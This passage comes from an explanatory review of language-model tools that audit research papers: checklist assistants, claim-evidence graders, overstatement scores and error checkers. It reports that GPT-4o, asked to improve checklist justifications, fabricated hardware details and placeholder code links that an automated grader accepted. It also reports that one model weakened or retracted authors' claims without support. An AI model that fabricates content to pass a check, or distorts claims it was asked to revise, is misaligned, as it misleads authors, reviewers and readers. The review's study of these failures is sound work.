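The team then tested what might happen if a conference used the assistant to check submissions. They gave another model, GPT-4o, the assistant's comments and had it rewrite the justifications without changing the paper. GPT-4o had three attempts, the same number the website allowed authors, and kept the highest-scoring justification for each question. The best of three scores can be high by luck, so the team submitted each chosen justification three more times. With 234 papers, this produced 702 scores per question, which the team compared with 702 for the original justifications.

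Average scores rose on every question except the last of the 15, on risks to human participants, where the assistant had already accepted many "NA" answers. Some of the gains may have been legitimate, since a justification that names the right section is better than one that doesn't. Others came from fabrication, as when GPT-4o described hardware that appeared in neither the paper nor the original justification, and gave a placeholder web address as the location of the code. The assistant scored these justifications 1.

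The prompt called for a justification that "accurately reflects the content of the paper", so GPT-4o fabricated statements without being told to lie. An honest author who asks a model to tidy up a checklist could therefore submit false statements without noticing. The test shows that fabrications can get past the assistant, but not how often, because the team did not count them. NeurIPS (2024) concluded in its own account that the assistant could help authors but might be a poor substitute for human review.

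A stronger grader would probably catch the invented hardware, because the paper was in the prompt and did not mention it. But a grader that can't open links can't tell whether the code at the placeholder address exists. It also couldn't catch the false hardware description if the author had put it in the paper too, because the checklist answer would match the paper. Keita and Homan similarly point out that the assistant can check that a paper claims to report error bars, but not that they came from real runs. They propose that software outside the authors' control record each computation and sign the results. This would tie the published numbers to a run, though a badly designed experiment could still receive a valid signature.

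An easier remedy is to ignore the justification and grade the paper itself, with a quotation for each positive label, as in Anand's audit. Authors who wanted a better score would then have to change the paper, where reviewers and later readers could see any false statement. The *Science* family of journals tried something similar in 2025, when a company called DataSeer filled in a reporting checklist for authors. According to STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*, DataSeer's checklists were much more thorough than those authors completed, but they took too much human work for routine use. The journals planned to develop a fully automated version from 2026.

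Authors also fill in checklists badly when they have no model to help them. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. They judged 44.9% of the justifications for "No" answers to be poor or in bad faith, usually because they were very short or empty. In 6% of the checklists, the answer to a main question contradicted the answers to its sub-questions. A simple program could detect these contradictions without a language model.

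Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for justifications, among other changes. The NeurIPS resubmissions suggest that authors would readily write more, but longer justifications need not mean better papers. Authors may also have a reason to answer "Yes" whenever they can. Jinnath and Zhao cite an analysis of 10,405 earlier submissions in which papers with more "Yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, although better papers may simply have earned more of them. De Wynter, however, assessed more than 2,000 papers on language models in *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* and considers conference checklists effective against some of the problems in them.

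### Ten research practices in the life sciences

The NeurIPS experiment did not establish how often a model's labels are right. Kniffert, Kathoefer and colleagues measured this on life-science papers in *Set-up, validation, evaluation, and cost-benefit analysis of an AI-assisted assessment*. They used commercial models to judge whether papers followed ten responsible research practices, such as randomisation and blinding (hiding from participants or researchers who received which treatment). Three people assessed 37 papers, and the team repeatedly rewrote its prompts to bring the models' answers closer to the human ones. It then tested the revised prompts on 15 more papers.

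The models reached 90% accuracy, compared with 86% for a single human reviewer. Accuracy on individual practices ranged from 40% to 100%. The models made more errors when a paper did not report a practice, because they tended to answer that the authors had followed it.

High overall accuracy can hide this tendency, just as high raw agreement can hide missed flaws. The NeurIPS assistant had the opposite tendency. It suggested improvements almost everywhere, probably in part because it was prompted to do so for every question. A model grader can be too lenient or too strict depending on its task and instructions, so an audit needs separate error rates for papers that report a practice and papers that don't.

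Some criteria are hard even for people to apply, as Toelch (2024), a team member, notes in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Assessing Responsible Research Practices*, slides on an early stage of the project. In one example, one model quoted a paper's stated objective, while another replied that the paper did not explicitly state a hypothesis. Either answer is defensible until the codebook specifies whether an objective counts as a hypothesis.

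Fifteen test papers are also too few to establish accuracy for each practice. Even if a model judged a practice correctly in all 15, the 95% Wilson interval for its true accuracy would extend down to about 80%. According to a public review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, one figure appears to combine the test papers with those used to tune the prompts, which would make the models look more accurate than they are. The best of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is now outdated, so newer models may do better. *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, which describes a similar tool for medical papers, used a much larger reference set of 303 articles. People coded each article twice, and an expert settled disagreements.

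Kniffert and colleagues conclude that a model could replace one human reviewer, but they list implementation time as a limitation. Besides paying computing fees, people must label the test papers and develop the prompts, which one researcher did by hand in this study. The human reviewers took an hour or less per paper, so replacing one saves at most an hour per paper. An audit of a few dozen papers may not save enough time to make up for the setup, but an audit of thousands easily could.

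### From checklists to whole papers

Conferences have since offered authors comments on the whole paper. Before the ICML 2026 deadline, Google's Gemini-based Paper Assistant Tool reviewed about 4,500 papers. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports 869 survey replies. Of the respondents, 92.1% said they would use the tool again, and 31% of those with experimental results said its comments had prompted them to run new experiments. Running a new experiment is a more substantial change than writing a longer justification, but these are again reports from volunteers, and the organisers do not say whether the experiments altered any conclusions.

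NeurIPS offered authors the same tool in 2026, as Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*. Reviewers could not see the tool's comments, so authors had little to gain from gaming it. They also could not use it to test a rewritten version, because each paper could go through only once.

NeurIPS designed a 2026 experiment on reviewers' use of language models, with the comparison group that the checklist study lacked. It randomly assigns participating reviewers, separately for each paper, to work without a model, use one freely, or use one with structured guidance.

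## Matching claims to evidence inside a paper

On the NeurIPS checklist, authors state once, for the whole paper, whether their claims reflect their results, but an auditor can check each claim separately. Claim-evidence extraction means listing a paper's claims and linking each one to the results that support or contradict it. Researchers have tested it mainly on general machine-learning papers, not on alignment papers.

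### One claim, step by step

In an invented example, a team fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion parameters on examples of honest replies. Before and after the training, the team gives the model 200 prompts that cast it as a salesperson who earns more by hiding a product's defects. A second language model labels 38% of the replies deceptive before the training and 4% afterwards. The team writes in the abstract, "Our method removes deception from language models."

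The model grader first finds the claims. It leaves out background and other people's findings, and it splits sentences that contain several claims, because some may be true and others false. The claims in this abstract are that deception stops, that the method stops it, and that the result holds for language models in general.

The grader then searches the rest of the paper for results that bear on each assertion. Here it should find the two percentages, the name of the model, the prompts and the description of the judge. It should also find any appendix result showing that the model still lies about other subjects.

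In the third step, the grader compares the wording with the results.

| | What the claim implies | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Deception of every kind | 200 sales role-plays |
| Model | Language models in general | One model with 8 billion parameters |
| Metric | The model no longer deceives | A model judge labels fewer replies deceptive, and 4% remain |
| Cause | The method produced the change | No comparison with a model fine-tuned on unrelated examples |

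The last row matters because any further training might have changed how the model plays a salesperson. The grader could label the claim "partially supported", because deceptive replies did become rarer.

That label would be the same for a slight exaggeration and a gross one, so some graders also score the degree of overstatement, for example from 0 for a well-stated claim to 1 for a badly overstated one. The abstract's claim should score near 1. The team could lower the score to near 0 by writing, "After fine-tuning, the share of one model's replies that a model judge labelled deceptive fell from 38% to 4% on 200 sales role-plays."

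### Finding the claims and the evidence

*Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models find claims and evidence, using a benchmark called CLAIM-BENCH. Four PhD students marked the claims and evidence in 100 papers on AI and machine learning, and other annotators marked 30 of the papers again. Six models then attempted the same task with three kinds of prompting. Single-pass prompting asks for all the claims, evidence and conclusions in one request. Three-pass prompting asks for each of these in turn, in that order. One-by-one prompting makes a separate request for the evidence behind each claim.

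The table gives each model's best results across the three methods.

| Model | Claims: precision | Claims: recall | Evidence: precision | Evidence: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Gemini-Exp-1114 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Llama 70B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
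| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

Every model was less precise with evidence than with claims. People also found evidence harder. When two annotators marked the same paper, their kappa was 0.66 for claims and 0.30 for evidence, partly because several passages can support one claim and annotators may choose different ones. The F1 between annotators was 0.76 for claims and 0.66 for evidence, while the best models reached 0.59 and 0.47.

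Splitting the task helped most with long papers. With single-pass prompting, Llama's recall fell from about 0.60 on short papers to 0.40 on papers of at least 20,000 tokens. With one-by-one prompting, it stayed between 0.76 and 0.78. There were exceptions. For example, GPT-4-Turbo's recall dropped on long papers with three-pass prompting but not with single-pass prompting. One-by-one prompting also produced more links (659 for Llama, compared with 145 in a single pass), and its runs often took more than 20 minutes. Some links joined passages more than 2,200 sentences apart, which Javaji and colleagues consider a likely source of false pairs.

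These models are now outdated, and newer results suggest that finding claims has become easier. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on peer reviews, and they extracted the reviewers' claims with F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.92. However, one of the two models had written the reference list of claims used for scoring, and a review is much shorter than a paper. Finding evidence is still difficult. *CGBench* (2025) tested four models on clinical genetics papers, where the best precision was 0.49 and the best recall was 0.84. All four listed more evidence than the expert curators had.

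Some of the extra items may be correct. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for answering questions about papers, notes that no dataset lists every individual claim in its papers, so some correct claims count as false positives.

### Scoring overstatement

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a system that retrieves the evidence for a claim and scores how much the claim overstates it. They used 659 papers from ICLR and 213 from NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences, all with public peer reviews. To limit the effect of disagreement among reviewers, they kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score.

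To label the data, eight open models first voted on which sentences in each abstract and introduction were the authors' own claims. They found 10,641, or about 12 per paper. CLAIM-BENCH has roughly three claim-evidence pairs per paper, so the students who labelled it probably left out many valid claims. The models then voted on which sentences, figures and tables in the body supported each claim. In manual checks, the models were right on more than 98% of 200 sentences and more than 91% of 100 claim-evidence pairs.

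At the scoring stage, each model scored a claim from 0 to 1 using only the paper's evidence, then again with each peer review added to the prompt. A reviewer might have pointed out a missing experiment or an unjustified generalisation that the model would otherwise overlook. For the training papers, James and colleagues kept every score, about 25 per claim, so that the final system could learn from the disagreements. For the test papers, they treated the average score as the correct answer.

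The reviews changed the scores only slightly. They raised the average by 0.028, and scores with and without reviews correlated at 0.79. Low scores tended to rise and high ones to fall. James and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, but random variation between two rounds of scoring would produce the same pattern. The reviews also brought the eight models' scores closer together, but all eight models had read the same reviews.

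James and colleagues then trained smaller models to do the panel's work. The retrieval model ranks passages by how likely they are to support a claim. Training raised the best model's score from 45.9 to 54.2 out of 100 on mean average precision, which is higher when supporting passages are nearer the top of the ranking. About 40% of the candidate passages in the test set counted as supporting, so a random order would score roughly 40. This share is high partly because the labelling rules accepted background information and the authors' conclusions as well as results.

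For the overstatement scores, the main measure is the concordance correlation coefficient:

ρ_c = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are the model's scores and the reference scores, s_xy is their covariance, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. If a model scored every claim exactly 0.3 too high, its Pearson correlation would be 1, but its concordance would be lower because the two means differ.

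| Model | Concordance | Pearson correlation | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, text only | 0.463 | 0.544 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning | 0.493 | 0.587 | 0.204 |
| Ovis2-34B | 0.493 | 0.509 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 0.323 | 0.428 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained on text | 0.529 | 0.593 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained on text and figures | 0.578 | 0.649 | 0.153 |

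After training, a small model outperformed larger ones, and adding figures and tables improved it further. But the scores in the table measure agreement with the eight-model panel, so a model could score well by learning the panel's mistakes. In a much smaller comparison with people, two PhD-level evaluators rated 30 claims and their evidence from 1 to 5. Their agreement with the automated scores was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The evaluators rated the evidence the models had selected, so this check could not reveal evidence the models had missed.

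### What should count as evidence?

If an audit accepts the authors' conclusions as evidence, a paper can support its claims by repeating them. In the invented example, the team could write in its conclusion that the method eliminates deception, and a retrieval model might offer that sentence as support for the abstract. Conclusions may be especially poor evidence. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts and conclusions tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections.

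Another option is to restrict the grader to one part of the paper. Ballakuraya, Mahyari and Srinivasan (2026), in *Do Methods Support the Claims?*, had GPT-4o compare the novelty claims in introductions with the methods sections of 20 ICLR papers. Evaluators rated how well its comments covered human reviewers' concerns, giving an average of 3.29 out of 5. A methods section can show that the team built what it announced, such as a new way of training for honesty, but the evidence that the training worked is in the results.

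*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter design. One model turned each paper into an evidence sheet that listed its methods, settings and numerical results, including cases where a rival method won. The sheet was supposed to leave out the authors' interpretations and words such as "promising". A second model then judged each claim against the sheet. It was told that some entries might still repeat the authors' opinions, and that repeating an opinion does not support it. It could label a claim as supported, overstated, contradicted, not covered by the sheet, or an interpretation that the results neither confirm nor refute.

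The judge labelled 482 claims from 20 computer science papers: 52% as supported, 5% as overstated or contradicted, 15% as interpretations and 28% as not covered. Two PhD students then labelled 40 of the claims from the same sheets without seeing the judge's labels. In that sample, both students agreed with 9 of the judge's 12 "supported" labels, but they did not both agree with any of its 12 "overstated" or "contradicted" labels. Liao and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions from the judge's labels.

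The rule against repeated opinions is still sensible, but it did not make the judge reliable at finding overstatement. If an audit published this judge's list of overstated claims, human readers would disagree with most of its accusations. The students agreed with each other on 30 of the 40 claims (kappa 0.66), so human disagreement alone does not explain the judge's failure. Two other students who checked claims against the full papers agreed more (kappa 0.78), though they judged different claims.

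### Would an overstatement score reward hedging?

Liao and colleagues built the judge for a study of how language models change authors' claims. They gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. They call a change defensive writing if it narrows or questions a claim and nothing in the material the model received supports the change. One example is writing that the results "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion when nothing in the paragraph casts doubt on it.

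OpenAI's GPT-6-astra added the most unsupported qualifications. Its revisions contained 0.94 per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals and 0.03 when it was asked only to polish the text. It weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted 7.9%. Models from Anthropic and DeepSeek added few qualifications under the same prompt.

Some of this caution corrected real faults. The students who read the full papers checked revisions made with a prompt that mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns. They agreed that GPT-6-astra had retracted 18 claims in this sample, and that eight of these were overstated or contradicted, eight were interpretations and none was supported. The added qualifications were less useful. Of 60 from three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong.

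Model reviewers still preferred the cautious versions. When another model deleted only the qualifications from 144 revisions, the average soundness score fell by 1.12 points out of 10 and the overall score by 0.82. The drop was larger where the deletion removed more words, so lost content may explain part of it. Four human readers had the opposite preference. They found GPT-6-astra's cautious paragraphs harder to read than its polished ones and thought the authors sounded less certain.

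An overstatement score could easily reward hedging in the same way. The model reviewers judged soundness by whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, which is close to what RIGOURATE measures. In a case study, James and colleagues rewrote one claim several times while keeping the evidence fixed. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85 for overstatement, and one beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The difference was justified because the paper contained no formal proof. But the scale doesn't penalize understatement. The team with the deception result could write that its method "may reduce deception in some settings" and probably score as well as it would with the precise sentence about 200 sales role-plays.

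Readers can learn what a team found only if the claim is precise, so an auditor could score understatement separately or check whether each claim names the model, the task and the measured change.

### The same claim with different evidence

A label also depends on what the labeller has read. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues studied 800 claims from reviews of 84 NeurIPS and ICLR papers, such as the claim that a paper lacks a particular experiment. Two models labelled each claim from the authors' discussion with the reviewers, and separately from the paper alone. A person settled disagreements between the models.

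| What the labeller read | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported | Not determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The discussion | 217 | 310 | 189 | 84 |
| The paper alone | 207 | 93 | 141 | 359 |

The two labels matched for 175 claims, or 21.9%. Chance alone would produce 20.4%, given how often each label occurs, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.02. The discussion shows how the authors respond to a criticism, and they may accept part of it. The paper alone is often not enough to resolve the criticism. An audit would reach very different percentages depending on which set of labels it used, though neither set is simply wrong.

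Two people also labelled 300 of the claims, and their answers matched the automated labels 90.3% of the time. This figure must apply to the labels made from the discussions, although one caption in the paper attributes it to the labels made from the paper alone. The paper-only set can't be the one compared, because it contains only 93 labels of "partially supported" and the comparison includes 117.

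Models that read only the papers matched the human labels at most 37.7% of the time. Answering "partially supported" to every claim would have matched 35.7% of them. The models may have reasoned badly, but they also didn't see the discussion, which probably influenced the human labels. A fair test of a model grader has to give it the same evidence the human labelers had.

### Claims that rest on other papers

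Authors also support claims by citing other work, and the cited paper may not show what they say it does. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) checks citations in two stages. A model first compares the claim with the cited paper's abstract. If the abstract neither supports nor contradicts the claim, the system retrieves the full text, selects up to two relevant passages and gives them to a second model.

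The system reached an F1 of 86.7 out of 100, compared with 82.2 for the best model that read only abstracts. The test had 91 items, so the gain is about four items. A language model created the contradictory examples by negating real citation sentences, and real miscitations may be subtler.

The models made different kinds of mistakes when given only abstracts. GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract did support, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 34% of the claims that the abstract could not settle as supported. Sadeghi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for the first stage because claims it marks "not enough information" are then checked against the full text.

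Starting with the abstract saves time, and the system settled 67% of cases there, but an overstated abstract can mislead it. If a later paper cited the invented team for the claim that fine-tuning removes deception, the abstract would appear to confirm the claim, and the system would stop before reaching the 200 sales role-plays.

### When the results are wrong

Suppose the team replaces its abstract with the precise sentence, but the script that counts the judge's labels skips long replies, which are the most deceptive. The true rate after training is 25%, not 4%. The new sentence matches the table in the paper, so a grader that compares the two would find no overstatement. James and colleagues describe their scores as a measure of how well claims fit the evidence in a paper, not of whether the science is correct. To find the counting error, someone would have to read the code, count the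 labels again or rerun the test. Wrong calculations and proofs also need a separate search, because a claim can match a calculation or proof that is itself wrong.

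## Searching published AI papers for objective errors

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) searched 2,500 published AI papers for objective errors only. These are mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong calculation, an invalid proof, a faulty formula or a number that differs between the text and a table. The peer-reviewed papers came from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal *TMLR*. They cover AI research in general, and the study gives no separate results for safety papers.

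### How the checker works

GPT-5 first reads the paper and lists the errors it finds. A second GPT-5 call rechecks each one and removes those it classifies as false alarms. It also marks an error as potentially substantive if the error could change a result, alter how readers interpret the findings, or confuse a typical reader in a non-obvious way. An invalid proof usually qualifies, while a typo that does not affect the main results does not. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then sorts the errors by where they appear, and GPT-5 proposes a correction or reports that no immediate fix exists. Checking a paper costs less than $0.50.

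The prompts for both GPT-5 passes prohibit comments on novelty, writing quality or choices in experimental design. This makes the output easier to verify, because a person can check a reported error by redoing a calculation or looking for a counterexample.

One error was in an ICLR 2021 paper on graph neural networks, which process data arranged as nodes joined by links. The paper's first theorem stated that the network gives different graphs different summaries if each of its component functions gives different outputs for different inputs. The network calculates a value for each node at every layer, then pools the values of the end nodes into one unordered collection. In the proof, the authors assumed that two graphs with the same collection must have the same value at each node and layer. The checker flagged this step because an unordered collection does not record where each value came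 from.

A human reviewer then found a counterexample using two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes. The nodes start at 0 and 2 in the first graph and at 1 and 3 in the second. A single layer swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, so different inputs still give different outputs. After the layer, the first graph has the values 1 and 3, and the second has 0 and 2. Each graph's values from before and after the layer are therefore 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the network gives both graphs the same summary and the theorem is false.

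Most of the errors were less serious. A robotics paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Another paper referred to Figure 7 instead of Figure 2.

### What the checker found

The checker flagged an average of 4.66 errors per paper, and 2,481 of the 2,500 papers (99.2%) had at least one flag.

| Venue | Papers | Flagged errors per paper | Papers with a potentially substantive error | Flagged errors per paper, first and last period |
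|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.49 | 23.8% | 4.1 (2018), 5.2 (2025) |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 4.68 | 30.8% | 3.8 (2021), 5.9 (2025) |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.28 | 36.0% | 5.0 (2022–23), 5.5 (2025) |

Mathematics and formulas accounted for 54.0% of the flags, text for 31.4%, tables and figures for 9.3%, and cross-references for 5.3%. Nearly every paper was flagged because the threshold is low, as it was for pitfalls in the security papers, and one wrong figure number is enough.

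The share of papers with a potentially substantive error is more informative, but it depends on a judgement about which people and the checker often disagreed. Among 263 errors that people confirmed, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the people marked 86, with 62 in common (a kappa of about 0.66). Bianchi and colleagues also report disagreements among the human readers and advise caution about the exact counts.

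To measure precision, the researchers drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag. They examined all 316 flags in these papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Some false alarms came from the software that converted the PDFs to text. In one case, it dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged a convergence rate that was correct in the original. In a different kind of false alarm, a paper used the letter Z for a vector of probabilities, and the checker flagged the definition as wrong, probably because papers usually use other letters.

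To measure recall, the team took five papers by its own members and made three altered copies of each, with six planted errors per copy. The checker ran three times on each copy and found 60% of the 90 errors on average. It was best at finding mathematical errors (66.7%) and worst at finding wrong cross-references (53.8%).

The team also examined the checker's proposed corrections for 240 confirmed errors. The checker proposed 207 corrections, of which 157 were right. The abstract reports this as correct fixes for 75.8% of the identified mistakes, but 75.8% is the share of proposed corrections that were right. The checker correctly fixed 65.4% of the mistakes.

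### Estimating the true number of errors

The precision and recall figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors a paper really contains. Multiplying the flags by the precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds the errors that the checker missed:

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 errors per paper

The estimate is uncertain, partly because the recall test was small. With 90 planted errors, the 95% interval for recall is about 50% to 70%, which alone puts the estimate between 5.6 and 7.8. The actual uncertainty is larger because the 90 errors came from only five papers.

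The precision figure may not apply to most of the papers either. Only about 27% of the 2,500 papers had a potentially substantive flag, and the team checked no others. If precision in the remaining papers were 60%, the estimate would fall to about 5.2. The people who confirmed the errors also built the checker and wrote the study, and they don't report how often two readers agreed that an error was real. A stronger test would use readers from outside the team and mix some invented flags in with the real ones.

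The largest uncertainty is whether the checker finds natural errors as easily as planted ones. An error in a published paper is one that its authors and reviewers missed, so it may be harder to notice than a planted error. If recall on natural errors were 30%, the estimate would double to about 13 errors per paper.

### Are newer papers really worse?

Bianchi and colleagues consider the rise over time robust and link it to the growth of the field. ICLR submissions grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for 2026, and this growth left authors rushed and reviewers overloaded. But the number of flags could also rise without any change in research quality.

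Longer files might explain the rise at NeurIPS, which began requiring appendices in the main PDF only from 2024–25. The team therefore repeated the NeurIPS analysis on the first ten pages of each paper. Both the number of flags and the share of papers with a potentially substantive error still increased, so longer files probably don't explain the whole rise. However, the pages themselves may have become denser, and a page with more equations has more chances for a mistake. The team did not count errors per equation or repeat the ten-page test for ICLR or TMLR.

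The checker might also raise more false alarms on recent papers. It had no search tool, so it had to rely on what GPT-5 had learned in training. In one case, that knowledge helped it detect that a paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million. But if a dataset or model was released after GPT-5's training, the checker could flag a correct statement about it as false.

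The precision test pooled papers from different years, so it cannot show whether this happened. If precision was 83.2% for NeurIPS papers from 2021 and the number of real errors stayed constant, precision would have to fall to about 54% by 2025 to explain the whole rise. The corresponding figures are 66% for ICLR and 76% for TMLR, so a false rise is much more plausible at TMLR than at NeurIPS. Checking equal numbers of flags from each year, with the dates hidden from the readers, would help settle the question.

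If the rise is real, possible causes include the use of language models as well as haste and overloaded reviewers. Authors increasingly write with these models, which can invent plausible details. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an automated check of 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Fake references differ from flawed proofs, but language models could also have introduced errors into recent AI papers. This could not explain any increase at ICLR between 2018 and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

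### Errors that made authors withdraw their papers

When authors withdraw a paper and explain what was wrong, the paper can be used to test whether a model finds a real, known error. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) started with 6,018 arXiv papers withdrawn because of critical errors, kept 1,225 whose authors had explained the error clearly, and tested models on a random 245 of these. About half of the 245 were in mathematics, 29% in physics and 15% in computer science.

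The idea came from the Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort to find errors in scientific papers with language models. Its name refers to a 2024 paper on flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. The authors multiplied a daily limit of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram by a body weight of 60 kilograms and got 42,000 instead of 420,000. As a result, the estimated exposure looked close to the limit when it was less than a tenth of the correct limit.

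Zhang and Abernethy asked each model for up to five critical problems per paper. Two other model calls judged whether any of these matched the authors' explanation of the error, and both had to agree for a match to count. OpenAI's o3 performed best, finding the known error in 48.2% of papers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 11.0% when it read PDFs and in 24.1% when it mostly read LaTeX source, the text file from which authors produce a PDF. A gap between two scores can therefore reflect file format rather than scientific ability.

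The choice of judge also had a large effect. Judging the same o3 reports, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a match in 80.4% of papers and o3 in 50.2%. Some of Gemini's matches were guesses. In one case, the authors had withdrawn their paper because of an error in equation 13, and the report described a fault in an equation without a number. Gemini rated the two as extremely likely to be the same error.

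Precision was even harder to establish, because a withdrawn paper can contain real errors that its authors never mentioned. o3's average precision was 55.0% according to one judge and 36.9% according to the other, and no person checked the flags. These figures are well below the GPT-5 checker's 83.2%, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The GPT-5 checker had a separate pass to remove false alarms, and it counted small errors that would not have led anyone to withdraw a paper.

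### Planted contradictions and real mistakes

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested one reviewing system on both planted and natural errors. To plant errors, they first had a model map how the statements in each of 257 papers from five AI conferences support one another. GPT-4.1 then rewrote passages to contradict the originals, producing 1,164 altered papers with one contradiction each. The team used the maps to grade each contradiction by its distance from a main claim, assuming that closer ones are more serious.

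One of the papers presents a defence for CLIP, a model that links images with text, against adversarial attacks (inputs altered to cause mistakes). The original states that CLIP can defend itself using its own image-processing component. The version with the most serious planted error states instead that this component is insufficient without retraining or outside models. The rest of the paper still describes a defence that needs neither, so a careful reader can find the contradiction by comparing passages. In a milder version, the planted error changes several experimental settings.

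The team's system uses Claude Sonnet 4 and reads each paper three times before writing a review. With four reviews per paper, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims. On the withdrawn papers that Zhang and Abernethy collected, it found the authors' stated error in only 16% of cases under a strict matching rule and 26% under a looser one.

Some of this gap probably reflects how easy the planted errors were to find. Human raters thought that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions did not flow naturally from the surrounding text, which could have made them easier for the system to detect. But the withdrawn papers were also mainly in mathematics and physics, whereas the system was designed for AI conferences. The system examines only the first ten pages in depth, and the median withdrawn paper had 14. Some authors also explained their withdrawals vaguely. One wrote only that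 Lemma 9 had a flaw, and the strict judge did not count a review that had questioned the proof of Lemma 9.

A narrower task may also help explain o3's much higher score on the withdrawn papers. Zhang and Abernethy asked only for critical problems, while Teo and colleagues' system had to write a full review with strengths, weaknesses and a score. The models also differed, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the model. Still, an auditor looking for errors has good reason to ask only for errors.

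### Google's Deep Review

Google released a public checker called Deep Review on 14 October 2026. It grew out of the Paper Assistant Tool, which authors had used before conference deadlines. *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the pilots had covered more than 15,000 manuscripts. A review takes 10 to 20 minutes and attaches each comment to the relevant passage.

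*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) explains why the tool does more than run one prompt many times. Suppose a model lists ten possible problems in each run and has a 10% chance of including a critical error. Ten runs should find about one critical error, but someone has to read about 100 comments to identify it. The tool instead divides the paper into sections and uses more computing power on the difficult ones. Separate agents examine each section with the full paper as context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to check for invented theorems or references.

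The team tested the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. It found 26 of the errors (89.7%), compared with 16 (55.2%) for a single prompt to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one paper, the single prompt accepted a false claim that the main theorem depended on, while the tool constructed a counterexample.

This result on natural errors is much better than those from the withdrawn papers, which suggests that newer models have narrowed the gap between natural and planted errors. The sample is small, though, with a 95% interval from about 74% to 96%, and the team had selected errors that were clearly verifiable. These errors had also already led to corrections or retractions, and the search function might have turned up the notices. Zhang and Abernethy denied their models web access for that reason, but Jayaram and colleagues describe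 no such precaution.

The benchmark also did not measure false alarms. In the pilots, which used an older model, 55.8% of respondents at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, and 64.8% at ICML considered the comments mostly or entirely factual. Some authors reported that the tool had marked a correct proof as wrong. But 11.6% of STOC respondents and 35.4% of ICML respondents reported that it had identified an error in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix.

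Outside assessments add few measurements. In *A review of Google's AI paper checker*, Byrnes (2026) calls Deep Review "impressive, flawed, and historic". In *No. 030* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, Torres (2026) repeats Google's benchmark result and mentions the mistaken objections to correct proofs.

An independent trial of a different model had more encouraging results on false alarms. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own research areas. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in a proof he had published with colleagues in 2023, in a section he had long doubted. Five correct flags out of five are compatible with a true precision as low as 57%, and the number of errors remaining in the other papers is unknown. But he was an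 expert in the subject and had not built the tool, so his confirmation is more convincing than a model judge's.

### Flaws that are not objective errors

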